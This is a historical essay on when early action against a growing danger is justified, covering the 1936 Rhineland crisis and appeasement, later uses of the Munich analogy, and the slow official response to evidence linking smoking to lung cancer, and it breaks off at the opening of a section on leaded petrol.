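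The Rhineland is the part of western Germany that borders France, Belgium and Luxembourg. The Treaty of Versailles, which the victors of the First World War imposed in 1919, barred Germany from keeping troops or fortifications west of the Rhine or within 50 kilometres of its east bank. Germany accepted this voluntarily in the Treaty of Locarno in 1925, and Britain and Italy guaranteed the arrangement. The demilitarised zone protected France. It also protected France's allies in eastern Europe, because the French army could march into western Germany if Hitler attacked them. Remilitarisation let Germany assemble for an attack in the west about a hundred miles further forward, as Parker (1956) pointed out, and moved its defensive line forward too.

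### The march into the zone

By January 1936 the French foreign minister, Pierre-Étienne Flandin, was convinced that a German move was imminent, according to *The Reoccupation of the Rhineland* (Watt, 1956). Ministers pressed the army to study possible responses. On 12 February, the day Hitler decided to go ahead, the war minister replied with a letter recommending that countermeasures be kept to a minimum to avoid giving an excuse for a conflict. The letter appears in *Decisive Battles* (2013), a military history blog that draws on two standard works, by J. T. Emmerson and Jean-Baptiste Duroselle.

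Nineteen German battalions entered the zone on Saturday 7 March. Most went to garrisons on the Rhine or east of it, and three continued to Aachen, Trier and Saarbrücken, near the frontier. Including the armed police already in the zone, Germany had about 35,000 men there. Hitler claimed that France had already broken the Locarno treaty by making a pact with the Soviet Union. He offered Germany's western neighbours 25-year non-aggression pacts and told the German parliament that Germany had no territorial claims in Europe.

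### Would the Germans have retreated?

Much of the case for acting in 1936 rests on what Germans said later. Hitler said that if the French had marched, his troops would have had to withdraw "with our tails between our legs". Alfred Jodl, an officer on the planning staff in 1936 and later Hitler's chief of operations, told the Nuremberg tribunal that the French covering army alone could have blown the German force to pieces.

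Both men had reasons to exaggerate. Hitler liked to show that he had kept his nerve when others had not. Jodl was on trial for planning wars of aggression, and the weaker the German army had been, the more defensive its plans would seem. Sources also differ on what Hitler told the Austrian chancellor, Kurt von Schuschnigg, in February 1938. In the version reproduced in Spartacus Educational's *Rhineland*, he says only that a French advance would have forced the Germans to withdraw. *Decisive Battles* quotes him as saying that they would have withdrawn perhaps 60 kilometres and held the French there.

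The German orders fit the second version better. On 2 March the war minister, Werner von Blomberg, ordered commanders to follow their existing battle orders if foreign troops crossed the frontier with offensive intent. According to Emmerson, these called for a fighting retreat to a line along the rivers Roer and Rhine and the Black Forest, where the army was to stop the enemy, and the force had 13 divisions behind it. Watt wrote that the troops were to withdraw if France acted, and Langworth, in *Churchill and the Rhineland*, says they had orders to turn back without resisting, but Blomberg's order contains no such instruction. Lemay (2006), in *La remilitarisation de la Rhénanie en 1936*, also concludes that the army never had orders to evacuate the Rhineland if France reacted strongly.

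So France could probably have pushed the three forward battalions back to the Rhine, but to clear the rest of the zone it would have had to cross the river against an army with orders to hold it. It is much more doubtful that a retreat would have brought Hitler down. Lemay found that the military leaders had wanted to remilitarise the Rhineland since late 1933, so they might have blamed Hitler only for his timing. The usual story is that his generals opposed the move and would have turned on him if it had failed, and according to Watt, Blomberg did panic a few days after the move and want to pull the three battalions back.

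A German retreat would have helped France greatly even if Hitler had stayed in power. The German foreign minister, Konstantin von Neurath, told the American diplomat William Bullitt that Germany would do nothing active abroad until it had "digested" the Rhineland. Once Germany had built fortifications there, he said, the countries of central Europe would realise that France could not enter Germany at will. The demilitarised zone was a holding measure in the sense used earlier, and France lost it in March 1936.

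### Why France did not march

France's advantage over Germany was in heavy artillery and trained reservists. Germany lacked such reservists because it had reintroduced conscription only in 1935, but France had to mobilise to use its own. Accounts that describe France as overwhelmingly superior can mislead. The Deutsches Historisches Museum, for example, compares only the 30,000 German troops that entered the zone with a whole French army of more than 600,000.

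France had no smaller force ready to send. Its army served behind the Maginot Line, a chain of frontier fortifications, and most conscripts had served for only a year. General Maurice Gamelin, the army's chief of staff, explained that the peacetime army was only the nucleus of the mobilised one and that none of its units could go to war at once. Record's *Appeasement Reconsidered* (2005) calls this the second greatest source of appeasement, after the misjudgement of Hitler's aims.

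The French command also greatly overestimated German strength in the Rhineland. It counted 265,000 men there according to Watt, and 235,000 according to *Decisive Battles*, because it included members of Nazi party organisations as well as soldiers. Watt attributes this to French intelligence, whereas the blog says the intelligence service considered the party formations nearly worthless and Gamelin's staff counted them anyway. Gamelin and the war minister concluded that any advance might lead to a general war and required general mobilisation, which would cost an estimated 30 million francs a day. The franc was already under pressure, an election was due within weeks, and the government was only a caretaker.

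The cabinet met repeatedly between 7 and 10 March. Georges Mandel, its toughest member, demanded immediate mobilisation. The navy and air force said they could not act without it, while other ministers thought mobilisation would ruin the economy. Gamelin offered a partial call-up that would have produced about 750,000 men. On 10 March he was also willing to consider an advance into the Saarland, the German district next to Lorraine. Each time, ministers postponed the decision and waited for British support.

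Schuker (1986), in *France and the Remilitarization of the Rhineland, 1936*, challenged the view that France simply lost its nerve, emphasising the constraints on its leaders. These constraints were real, but French governments had created several of them by building an army that could only defend France while promising allies in the east that it would attack Germany. After Flandin's alarm, they also had two months to plan something less than full mobilisation. That was too little time to reorganise the army, but enough to prepare the advance into the Saarland that Gamelin improvised in March.

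### British opinion

Britain had promised at Locarno to defend the zone, but few people in Britain wanted to. On 9 March, newspapers from the left-wing *Daily Herald* to the conservative *Morning Post* opposed action. Lord Lothian, a Liberal politician, told Flandin that the Germans were only going into their own back garden. When the Conservative politician Leo Amery warned ex-servicemen at a dinner in Leicester that Britain's existence was at stake, they took the German side.

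Most of these people were not pacifists. In the Peace Ballot, an unofficial national poll in 1935, about 6.8 million people favoured using military measures against an aggressor if necessary, and 2.4 million opposed it. They just did not see the remilitarization of the Rhineland as aggression. Huang (1973), in *The British Perception of the Remilitarization of the Rhineland, 1936*, a Harvard undergraduate thesis based on government papers, found the same belief among officials. They had considered responses for three months, but assumed throughout that the Rhineland was German territory and eventually dismissed information that did not fit this assumption.

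Winston Churchill later wrote of the allies in March 1936 that "they had only to act to win," but he was much more cautious at the time. Langworth shows that Churchill, who was hoping for a post in the government, called for joint action through the League of Nations and suggested that the World Court decide whether the French-Soviet pact had voided the Locarno treaty. If the court agreed with Germany, he wrote, the League could not seriously challenge what Hitler had done. Langworth thinks Churchill would have supported a French advance, but Churchill did not publicly demand one.

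### Munich and the debate about appeasement

In March 1938 Hitler annexed Austria, and then demanded the Sudetenland, the border region of Czechoslovakia where most of the country's 3.25 million Germans lived. France had a treaty to defend Czechoslovakia, but Britain did not. Neville Chamberlain, Britain's prime minister since 1937, flew to Germany three times that September. At Munich, Britain, France, Germany and Italy agreed to transfer the Sudetenland to Germany without including the Czechs in the talks. In March 1939 Hitler occupied Prague and the Czech lands around it. Britain and France then promised to defend Poland, and declared war when Germany invaded it in September.

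Appeasement, the policy of reducing tension by settling an opponent's grievances, had a good reputation before this. Record describes how Britain used it between 1896 and 1903 to turn the United States from a possible enemy into a friend, by giving way over a canal in Central America and the borders of Alaska and Venezuela. He cites the political scientist Stephen Rock, who argues that appeasement can succeed only if the opponent is not irrevocably committed to the behaviour the other side wants to change, and wants something the other side can safely give. Hitler met neither condition, because he wanted to conquer eastern Europe and thought war was the only way to do it.

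The traditional view is that Britain and France could easily have stopped Hitler. Churchill said in 1946 that no war in history had been easier to prevent. William Shirer, an American journalist who had reported from Berlin, argued in *The Rise and Fall of the Third Reich* (1960) that March 1936 was the last chance to stop Hitler without risking a serious war. Lord Halifax, foreign secretary at the time of Munich, agreed in his memoirs that telling Hitler to withdraw in 1936 would have broken his power to do greater harm, but added that no section of British opinion would have supported it.

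Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, argue that British leaders understood the Nazi threat and did not expect concessions to prevent a war. On their account, these leaders thought the balance of power had already moved in Germany's favour by 1936, and gave way to postpone the war until Britain had rearmed. This is hard to reconcile with Record's account, in which Chamberlain believed that territory would satisfy Hitler and could not imagine that any statesman would risk another world war. Barros, Imlay and colleagues (2009) debated the buying-time argument with Ripsman and Levy in *Correspondence*. *When states appease* (2014) also attributes appeasement to Chamberlain's strong electoral reasons to spend money at home rather than on the armed forces.

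Chamberlain may have hoped for peace and rearmed in case he was wrong. But whether the delay helped depends on what each side gained from it, not on his motives.

### When would war have been cheapest?

| | March 1936 | September 1938 | September 1939 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German army | One year into conscription, with few trained reservists | About 55 divisions, some poorly equipped | 73 to 75 divisions |
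| Allies in the east | Czechoslovakia and Romania encouraged France; Poland was evasive | Czechoslovakia had a large army and modern border fortifications | Poland; the Soviet Union had made a pact with Hitler |
| British public | Opposed to action | Not behind a war | Behind the government |
| What Hitler seemed to want | Equal rights for Germany | All German speakers in one state | Rule over other nations |

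The estimates of German divisions in 1938 and 1939 come from Jodl's testimony. He also testified that the army had only 27 or 28 divisions in April 1938. According to *No Guilt Felt*, a press report of July 1946, his lawyer claimed that France, Poland and Czechoslovakia together could have fielded more than six times as many divisions as Germany in 1938. Germany had an estimated 55 divisions that autumn, so the three countries would have needed more than 330, which is not credible. Poland was also not an ally of the Czechs, and took some of their territory just after Munich.

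The evidence that Germany was weak in 1938 is better, because some of it dates from before the outcome. General Ludwig Beck, the chief of the German general staff, resigned that August because he thought an attack on Czechoslovakia would bring a war that Germany would lose. Jodl said later that Germany had only five regular and seven reserve divisions to hold its unfinished western defences against about 100 French divisions. A year later the Czech army no longer existed, and Germany had the Czech tanks and arms factories.

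The extra year helped Britain more in the air. In September 1938 it had very few modern fighters and its chain of radar stations was incomplete, and it needed both to survive in 1940. But the danger from the air was smaller in 1938 than British leaders feared, because German bombers did not yet have bases in France and Belgium.

Britain and France would probably have lost the least by fighting in 1936. Germany had no western fortifications and, if it had fought, could not have beaten a mobilised France. Britain and France would have lost more in a war in 1938, but on land they would still have done better than in the war that began in 1939. The main reason to doubt this is that the French army might not have attacked in force. When most of the German army was in Poland in September 1939, the French advanced a few kilometres into the Saarland and soon withdrew. If they had done the same in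 1938, the Czechs would have fought largely alone.

The allies' military advantage declined as the political case for using it grew. According to RealClearHistory's *Reflecting on the Rhineland Crisis* (2026), the British ambassador in Berlin, Horace Rumbold, warned the Foreign Office as early as April 1933 that Hitler meant to carry out what he had written in *Mein Kampf*. But until 1939 Hitler's actions also fitted a more limited aim of undoing the Versailles treaty and uniting the Germans, which many people in Britain thought was fair. The occupation of Prague ended that interpretation, because the people there were overwhelmingly Czech. It also gave Chamberlain the public support he had lacked in 1938.

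For a government that wanted to be sure, action was therefore justified only from March 1939. By a lower standard, it was justified from March 1936, when Hitler broke a treaty that Germany had signed freely and that he had promised to respect. The breach did not prove that he wanted to conquer Europe, but it was enough to justify defending the demilitarized zone. Both the treaty's guarantors and the victims of the breach had a legal right to do so, whatever Hitler planned next.

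Record argues that war was coming as long as Hitler remained in power, and that little could have deterred him. He uses this to defend the leaders of the 1930s, who could not have known it. But if he is right, waiting could change only when the war came and on what terms, and the democracies fought it on much worse terms. France fell in six weeks in 1940, and by Record's estimate the Second World War killed perhaps 40 million more people than the First.

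### How a successful intervention might have looked

Suppose France had mobilised on 8 March 1936 and driven the Germans back across the Rhine, with a few hundred dead on each side, and Hitler had then lost power. Nobody would have known about the war and genocide this prevented. Historians would have read Hitler's offer of a 25-year peace and British newspapers calling his move reasonable, and they would have seen France invade a country that had only sent soldiers into its own towns.

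In 1923 France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial district, because Germany had fallen behind on its reparations. The occupation turned foreign opinion against France and gave German nationalists a grievance. A French advance in 1936 would have invited comparison with the Ruhr, and RealClearHistory suggests that historians might have criticised it as an overreaction to a non-violent move. German nationalists could have claimed for decades that France had overthrown a government that wanted peace. The French public would have remembered the dead and the cost of mobilisation.

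This affects what leaders are willing to do. A prime minister who acts early has to answer for visible losses, and can only argue that waiting would have been worse. Chamberlain faced the opposite incentive in 1938. Crowds cheered him when he came home from Munich, and the consequences of the agreement took months to appear.

### The Munich lesson after 1945

Since the war, politicians have often used Munich as an argument for fighting early. Anthony Eden had been foreign secretary during the Rhineland crisis and was prime minister when Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal in July 1956. According to Henderson's *Hitler and the Rhineland, 1936*, Eden had the Rhineland in mind. Britain and France invaded that autumn in collusion with Israel, but American pressure on the pound forced Britain to stop within days. Egypt kept the canal, and Eden resigned two months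 later. Nasser had taken over a company on Egyptian territory, and the fear that he would go on to dominate the Middle East was based largely on Hitler's example.

President Lyndon Johnson said that if he left Vietnam to the Communists he would be doing "exactly what Chamberlain did". He expected other countries in Southeast Asia to fall next. Record objects that North Vietnam's aims did not extend beyond the former French Indochina. After the Communists won in 1975, Laos and Cambodia also had Communist governments, but Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia did not. By then the war had killed more than 58,000 Americans and well over a million Vietnamese.

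The analogy has also supported wars that achieved their immediate aims. Henderson, who was Britain's ambassador in Washington during the Falklands war, says that the Rhineland was at the forefront of Margaret Thatcher's mind when she decided to resist Argentina's invasion in 1982. The analogy also seems to have influenced George H. W. Bush after Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990. In both cases the aggressor had already taken someone else's territory, so the argument for driving it out didn't depend on guesses about its larger ambitions.

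The invasion of Iraq in 2003 did depend on such a guess. It was a preventive war, which a state starts because it expects a threat to grow, not because an attack is imminent. Richard Perle, who chaired an advisory board at the American defence department, admitted in August 2002 that an attack might provoke Saddam Hussein into using chemical and biological weapons. But he argued that the danger would only increase, just as war with Hitler had become worse after Munich. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, answered people who wanted more proof by saying that countries had once thought they lacked enough evidence against Hitler too, and that millions had died as a result.

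Rumsfeld's argument could be made against any suspected enemy, because it treats missing evidence as a reason to hurry. It also assumes that the enemy is getting stronger, which was true of Germany from 1936 to 1939 but not of Iraq. Record thought there was a moral and legal case for overthrowing Saddam, but judged that 12 years of war and sanctions had already broken the Iraqi threat. United Nations inspectors had returned in November 2002 and were still looking for weapons in March 2003, when the United States told them to leave. American investigators later found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear programme.

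The invaders were right that the Iraqi army would be easy to defeat, and they took Baghdad in three weeks. The occupation was far deadlier. By the end of 2011 nearly 4,500 American soldiers had died, along with more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians. The case also differs from 1936, when France lost the restraint that had kept Germany in check, because the restraints on Iraq were still working when the United States abandoned them in 2003.

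## Cigarettes: an industry already entrenched when the evidence came

In 1948, two years before scientists published strong evidence that cigarettes cause lung cancer, surveys found that 82% of British men and 41% of women used tobacco. Annual consumption per person had risen from 30 ounces of tobacco in 1900 to 71 ounces in 1951, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1954). Elliot (2001) describes how soldiers and civilians relied on cigarettes as a stimulant or a sedative during the Second World War, which made smoking seem essential to social life.

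The British government relied on tobacco tax, which supplied 16% of its revenue in 1950, according to Berridge's *The Policy Response to the Smoking and Lung Cancer Connection*. In April 1956 the finance minister, Harold Macmillan, told parliament that the tax raised about as much as the state spent on the National Health Service, poverty relief and welfare foods combined (Hansard, 1956). A health minister who wanted to act against cigarettes had to persuade the Treasury as well as smokers.

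### The studies of 1950

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors thought that better diagnosis explained the increase. Others suspected exhaust fumes, dust from tarred roads, or tobacco. In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, Doll and Hill (1950) compared 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals with 709 patients who had other diseases, matched by sex and age and usually from the same hospital. Interviewers asked all of them how much they had smoked during their lives. This is a case-control study, which compares the pasts of people who have a disease with the pasts of people who do not.

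An American study had appeared a few months earlier. Ernest Wynder, a medical student, had begun collecting case histories after he saw the autopsy of a man who had smoked two packs a day. The surgeon Evarts Graham, a heavy smoker who doubted that smoking caused lung cancer, gave Wynder access to his own patients' records, according to The ASCO Post's *Paving the Way for the Surgeon General's Report*. Wynder and Graham reported on 684 cases in *Tobacco smoking as a possible etiologic factor in bronchiogenic carcinoma*. Doll and Hill started without knowing of this work, and their results agreed with it.

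| | Lung cancer patients | Comparison patients |
|---|---|---|
| Doll and Hill: men who had never smoked regularly | 0.3% (2 of 649) | 4.2% (27 of 649) |
| Doll and Hill: women who had never smoked regularly | 31.7% (19 of 60) | 53.3% (32 of 60) |
| Doll and Hill: male smokers on 25 or more cigarettes a day | 26.0% | 13.5% |
| Wynder and Graham: male non-smokers | 1.3% | 14.6% |
| Wynder and Graham: men on more than 20 cigarettes a day | 51.2% | 19.1% |

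The London men with lung cancer included about 320 smokers for each non-smoker, and the other men only 23, a fourteenfold difference. The gap between 0.3% and 4.2% non-smokers looks small because nearly every man smoked. Smoking was also hard to suspect without a careful count, since most healthy men smoked too.

Doll and Hill estimated that the risk rose roughly in proportion to the amount smoked. Among people over 45, those who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day seemed about 50 times as likely as non-smokers to develop lung cancer, though Doll and Hill called these figures speculative. They also checked whether the interviewers had been biased. Hospitals had wrongly told the interviewers that 209 patients had lung cancer, and these patients' smoking histories resembled those of the other patients without the disease. The cancer could not have caused the smoking, because the smoking always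 began before the disease.

Some of the evidence did not fit a link between smoking and lung cancer. Patients who inhaled seemed no more likely to have the disease than those who did not, and deaths had risen much faster than tobacco consumption. Nobody had found a convincing carcinogen in the smoke. Doll and Hill still concluded that smoking was "an important factor" in causing lung cancer.

German scientists had found the link earlier. In 1939 Franz Müller compared 86 men with lung cancer with 86 healthy men, and found 56 heavy smokers among the patients and 31 among the healthy men. Post-war scientists knew of at least some of this work. Doll and Hill cited Müller on the first page of their paper, but not a more careful study from the University of Jena, published in 1943. *Inhaling Democracy*, a history of West German cigarette advertising, points out that the German research came from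 a country whose government had campaigned against smoking, whereas Britain and the United States had endorsed smoking during the war. Specialists had a warning by 1939, but 1950 is a fairer warning date for governments.

Because patients may misremember their habits, Doll and Hill next ran a cohort study, in which they asked healthy people about their smoking and waited to see who died. It covered more than 34,000 male British doctors, according to The Health Foundation. *The Mortality of Doctors in Relation to Their Smoking Habits* (Doll and Hill, 1954) gave the first results, for men aged 35 and over. In less than two and a half years, 36 of them had died of lung cancer, and all 36 had smoked. A much larger American study by Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn had similar results that year. *When truth is unwelcome* (Thun, 2005) reports that Doll was nevertheless surprised by the "great reluctance"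 of most cancer researchers and physicians to accept the conclusion.

### How American companies organised doubt

In 1953 Wynder and Graham announced that cigarette tar painted on the backs of mice had produced tumours. Critics of the statistics had asked for the laboratory evidence this provided, and it frightened both investors and smokers. That December the heads of most of the big American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired John Hill, who ran a leading public relations firm. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill persuaded them to support science rather than shun it, and to use it to sow doubt.

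On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. It said experts disagreed about the cause of lung cancer and there was no proof that cigarettes were one of the causes. It also called people's health "a basic responsibility, paramount to every other consideration in our business", and promised to pay for research through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee.

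The committee made the companies look willing to learn the truth. Much of its money went to general research on cancer and heredity, which could continue for decades without settling whether cigarettes were dangerous. Its associate scientific director, Robert Hockett, had been the first scientific director of the sugar industry's research foundation, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*.

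The companies' spokesmen also kept changing the proof they wanted. They answered the patient studies by saying that statistics could not establish a cause, and the mouse experiments by saying that mouse skin was not a human lung. Each objection had some scientific merit, but together they left no practical way to satisfy the industry. The makers of leaded petrol had similarly put the burden of proof on their critics thirty years earlier.

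Hill's staff pressed editors and broadcasters to report both sides. Journalists who did so could feel they were being fair, although one side was a growing body of independent research and the other was largely a few sceptics whom the industry promoted and often paid. The industry used the same approach on other questions. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* cites a Philip Morris memorandum requesting $6,000 for an academic, J. J. Boddewyn, to write a report that would, among other things, "refute claims that Marlboro marketing activities are aimed at children". According to *Harmful Marketing*, a campaign presented as helping parents stop their children smoking was meant to reassure politicians who were considering restrictions.

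Internal documents, most of which became public through lawsuits in the 1990s, show how much the companies knew.

| Year | Document | What it said |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | Literature review by a chemist at R. J. Reynolds | Clinical studies tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer |
| 1958 | Report by British industry scientists after visiting American companies and laboratories | With one exception, the people they met believed that smoking causes lung cancer |
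| 1963 | Memorandum by the chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson | Nicotine is addictive, and the company is in the business of selling it |
| 1969 | Brown & Williamson marketing memorandum | "Doubt is our product" |

One chemist wrote the 1953 review, and his wording was cautious, so it does not prove that the executives who signed the Frank Statement were lying. By 1958 that defence was very weak, yet the companies kept publicly denying for decades that anyone had proved the link.

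Historians disagree about how much of the scientific controversy was genuine. Berridge reports that Allan Brandt, who testified against the companies, dates the American consensus to the mid-1950s. Colin Talley and colleagues argue that a legitimate dispute lasted until 1964, though two of them had worked for the industry's law firms. The statistician Ronald Fisher advised British manufacturers, but he also sincerely opposed anti-smoking publicity. He could point to a real puzzle in the results on inhaling, and the companies could exploit doubts like these without inventing them.

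### Delay in Britain

British manufacturers relied on their close wartime relationship with the government and were uneasy about the American publicity campaign. In 1954 they gave £250,000 for research, which the Medical Research Council controlled. According to an American visitor in 1956, the manufacturers didn't know which projects their money had paid for. Britain still did not act much sooner than the United States, which suggests that organised doubt was not the main cause of delay.

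A panel chaired by the government's actuary reported in November 1953 that the association between smoking and lung cancer was real and that there was a "strong presumption" that smoking was the cause. In January 1954 the health minister, Iain Macleod, wrote in a private letter that "the Welfare State and much else is based on tobacco smoking". In February he reported the panel's findings to parliament and promised only more research.

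In 1956, after the cabinet had approved another statement on the danger of smoking, Macmillan wrote in his diary, "I only hope it won't stop people smoking!" Notes of a cabinet meeting that year record that he blocked a health campaign because of the tobacco revenue (Kay, 2008, *Smoking cynicism and sheer muddled thinking*). Hansard's *Tobacco duty revenue* quotes Peter Thorneycroft, his successor at the Treasury, as saying openly in early 1957, "We at the Treasury do not want too many people to stop smoking". When one member of parliament referred that February to the "known connection" between smoking and lung cancer, others shouted "Not known" (Hansard, 1957).

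Berridge argues that money was only part of the explanation. The government's chief medical officer distrusted "purely statistical" evidence, and air pollution was a plausible rival cause. Ministers feared spreading panic about cancer and doubted voters would accept advice about a popular habit. She criticises histories that divide participants into heroes and villains. Her account makes the hesitation before the panel's report in 1953 easier to excuse. It does much less to excuse the government's conduct in the years afterwards, when officials had the panel's conclusion and the permanent secretary at the health ministry was still advising them to keep the subject "as quiet as we are allowed to".

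### Reports, restrictions and lawsuits

The Royal College of Physicians refused in 1956 to advise the public on smoking. Under a new president it changed its mind and published *Smoking and Health* in March 1962. Its recommendations included public education, higher taxes, and limits on advertising, sales to children and smoking in public places (Berridge 2007, *Medicine and the Public*). The report sold out within days, but the government chose health education and voluntary limits on advertising. Officials opposed a tax rise because it would hurt the poor and tobacco growers in Rhodesia. Lord Hailsham, the minister in charge, assured the manufacturers that the government did not want "any catastrophic change in smoking habits".

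In 1957 the American surgeon general, the government's chief public health spokesman, called smoking a cause of lung cancer. On 11 January 1964 his office published the report that changed policy. The Federal Trade Commission then proposed warnings, on packets and in advertisements, that smoking could cause death from cancer. In 1965 Congress instead required a warning on packets that smoking "may be hazardous", and for several years blocked compulsory warnings in advertisements.

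| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarette advertising on television ends | 1965 | 1971 |
| Warnings on packets | 1971 | 1966 |
| Smoke-free workplaces, including bars | 2006 in Scotland, 2007 elsewhere | State by state from the 1990s |
| Adults who smoke | About one in ten in 2026 | 43% in 1964, 18% in 2012, about 11% in 2023 |

Litigation took longest. American smokers who sued almost always lost until the 1990s, when state governments sued to recover what they had spent on treating sick smokers. In 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to accept limits on marketing. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public.

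### Deaths averted and deaths not averted

In *Tobacco Control and the Reduction in Smoking-related Premature Deaths*, Holford, Meza and colleagues (2014) estimated what the American measures achieved. They reconstructed how many people in each birth cohort had started and stopped smoking, and modelled how many would have done so if tobacco control had never begun. They combined both histories with the death rates of smokers, former smokers and people who had never smoked.

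The University of Michigan's *Millions of lives saved since surgeon general's tobacco warning 50 years ago* estimates that smoking killed 17.7 million Americans between 1964 and 2012, and that tobacco control prevented another 8.0 million early deaths. The people saved, about two-thirds of them men, gained an average of 19.6 years of life. Tobacco control prevented 11% of the expected deaths in the first decade and 48% between 2004 and 2012.

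The estimate depends on how much Americans would have smoked without tobacco control, which nobody could observe. The range of 7.4 to 8.3 million reported by 2 Minute Medicine reflects different assumptions about this, but under all of them tobacco control accounts for most of the decline. Some people would probably have stopped anyway as the evidence spread. But the model makes the figure too low by using risks from 1999, which understate the danger to recent smokers, and by leaving out second-hand smoke. The Dish's *The Lives Saved By Tobacco Control* (2014) reports that Kenneth Warner, one of the researchers, thought about 10 million would be a better total, counting second-hand smoke and the two years since 2012.

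Delay did not cause all of the 17.7 million deaths, because many of these people had smoked for decades by 1964 and some would have continued under any policy. Lung cancer usually takes decades to develop, so measures introduced in 1954 would have saved few people at first and many more from the 1970s onwards. There was also no single date after which it was too late to act. In the 50-year follow-up of the British doctors' study, men who stopped smoking at 50 gained about six years of life, and those who stopped at 30 gained about ten. With each year of delay, some smokers lost years of life that they could not recover, and more teenagers started smoking.

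### What was justified, and when

In 1950 governments had two large studies linking smoking to lung cancer, but Doll and Hill called theirs a preliminary report. This evidence justified warning the public and paying for faster research, which would have done little harm if the link had turned out to be false, but it did not justify taking cigarettes away from the four-fifths of British men who smoked.

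By the end of 1954 the cohort studies had answered the most serious objection, that sick people might misreport their habits. Official warnings, restrictions on advertising to young people and a tax increase were justified from then on. Governments took the mildest of these measures about a decade later. By 1964 they had grounds for nearly everything they eventually did about smokers' own health, although strong evidence on second-hand smoke came only in the 1980s.

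A complete ban would probably have failed on any of these dates. Too many voters were addicted, and the American prohibition of alcohol, which ended in 1933, had recently shown how smugglers profit from a ban. Bhutan, where far fewer people smoked, banned tobacco sales in 2004 and lifted the ban in 2021. Tobacco Reporter's *A Generation Apart* (2026), from the industry's trade press, attributes the reversal to smuggling from neighbouring countries.

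A higher tax was the most promising alternative, and Britain had already tried it for another reason. In April 1947 the finance minister, Hugh Dalton, raised the tobacco duty by half to save dollars spent on American tobacco. He hoped to cut consumption by a quarter (Hansard, 1947). Revenue rose by 27% in the following year, and more than a decade later the industry was still complaining that it had lost three million smokers, according to the health service magazine HSJ. That figure may be too high, because Doll and Hill noticed that many people who cut down soon went back to smoking as much as before. Even so, Dalton's increase showed that the Treasury could collect more money from fewer cigarettes, so protecting revenue was a poor excuse for inaction in the 1950s.

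### Banning sales to the next generation

A generational ban is meant to avoid taking cigarettes from people who already depend on them. Britain's Tobacco and Vapes Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, bans shops from selling tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, however old they become. The ban starts on 1 January 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *Under-18 Sales Ban Extended To Nicotine Products And All Vapes* (2026). Britain's existing adult smokers, about 5.3 million people, can go on buying cigarettes.

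New Zealand passed a similar law in December 2022, but a new government repealed it in February 2024, before it had stopped any sales. The incoming finance minister had said the extra tobacco revenue would help pay for tax cuts. The Maldives has gone further than Britain. Since November 2025 it has forbidden anyone born in 2007 or later, including tourists, to buy or use tobacco.

Opponents object that the British law will treat two adults born a day apart differently for life. The law firm Sentinel Legal (2026) has begun a court challenge on this and other grounds. The law is also disputed in relation to Northern Ireland, where some European Union trade rules still apply. Emerson (2026), in *UK's 'generational ban' on tobacco will give Dublin a headache*, reports that seven member states, all with significant tobacco industries, have raised concerns or objections. Denmark dropped plans for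 a similar ban in 2022 because it feared breaking the same rules.

The main practical objection to a generational ban is smuggling. In the foreword to Buckland's *Smoke gets in your eyes*, Christopher Snowdon of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank that has taken money from tobacco companies, predicts that sales will move to the black market and that older friends will buy cigarettes for younger ones. Tobacco Reporter points to Australia, where rival gangs supplying illegal tobacco have carried out shootings and arson attacks. But Australia's problem followed very high taxes on all smokers and tight limits on vapes, so it is a better argument against those policies than against a ban that initially affects only 18-year-olds. No country has had a generational ban for long enough to show whether it works.

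### How early to restrict vaping

Vapes, or e-cigarettes, heat a liquid that usually contains nicotine rather than burning tobacco. They became popular only in the 2010s, so nobody can yet know the effects of fifty years of use. *Employing the Precautionary Principle to Evaluate the Use of E-Cigarettes* argues from the history of cigarettes that governments should act before they have complete proof. More than a million British children have tried vaping and over 370,000 vape regularly, according to government estimates cited by Lewis Silkin. Northern Ireland's chief medical officer, Michael McBride, warns that the long-term risks "will not become apparent for some time" and says there is evidence that vaping leads young people to cigarettes (The Irish Post, *New law bans sale of cigarettes to anyone born after 2008*, 2026).

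This last claim faces a difficulty that Doll and Hill considered in 1950, which is that two things can be correlated because they share a cause. Doll and Hill could think of no common cause that would make people smoke and give them lung cancer decades later. Teenagers who vape are more likely to smoke later, but here a common cause is easy to think of, since a teenager who takes risks may be drawn to both.

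Vapes also differ from cigarettes in that many people use them to stop smoking. An unnecessary warning about cigarettes in 1950 would have done little harm, because a person who gave up smoking lost only the pleasure of it. But Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, has found that nicotine vapes help more people to quit smoking than patches or gum do. An early restriction on vapes will cause deaths if it sends adults back to cigarettes.

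The British law therefore treats children and adults differently. Since 29 October 2026 it has barred shops from selling any vape or nicotine product to under-18s, but adults can still buy them, including those born too late ever to buy cigarettes legally. An advertising ban is due in June 2027, and the government is considering limits on flavours, packaging and displays. Limits on flavours are the hardest to judge, because flavours attract children but help some adults stay off cigarettes. Ministers could lift a flavour ban if smoking rose, so it could serve as a holding measure, but only if someone measures smoking among adults as closely as vaping among children.

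## Leaded petrol: a warning at the start, and a century of use

A chemist warned about leaded petrol before it went on sale, whereas more than four-fifths of British men used tobacco before scientists had strong evidence against it. In 1922, William Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would hang low over busy streets and seriously endanger public health. At that time no car needed leaded petrol, and hardly anyone's living depended on it. American filling stations began selling it on 1 February 1923.

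### Why lead, and what else would have worked

A petrol engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air before a spark ignites it. The more it compresses the mixture, the more work it gets from each gallon. But with the ordinary petrol of the 1920s, high compression made the mixture burn too violently. Drivers heard this as a "knock", and it could damage the engine.

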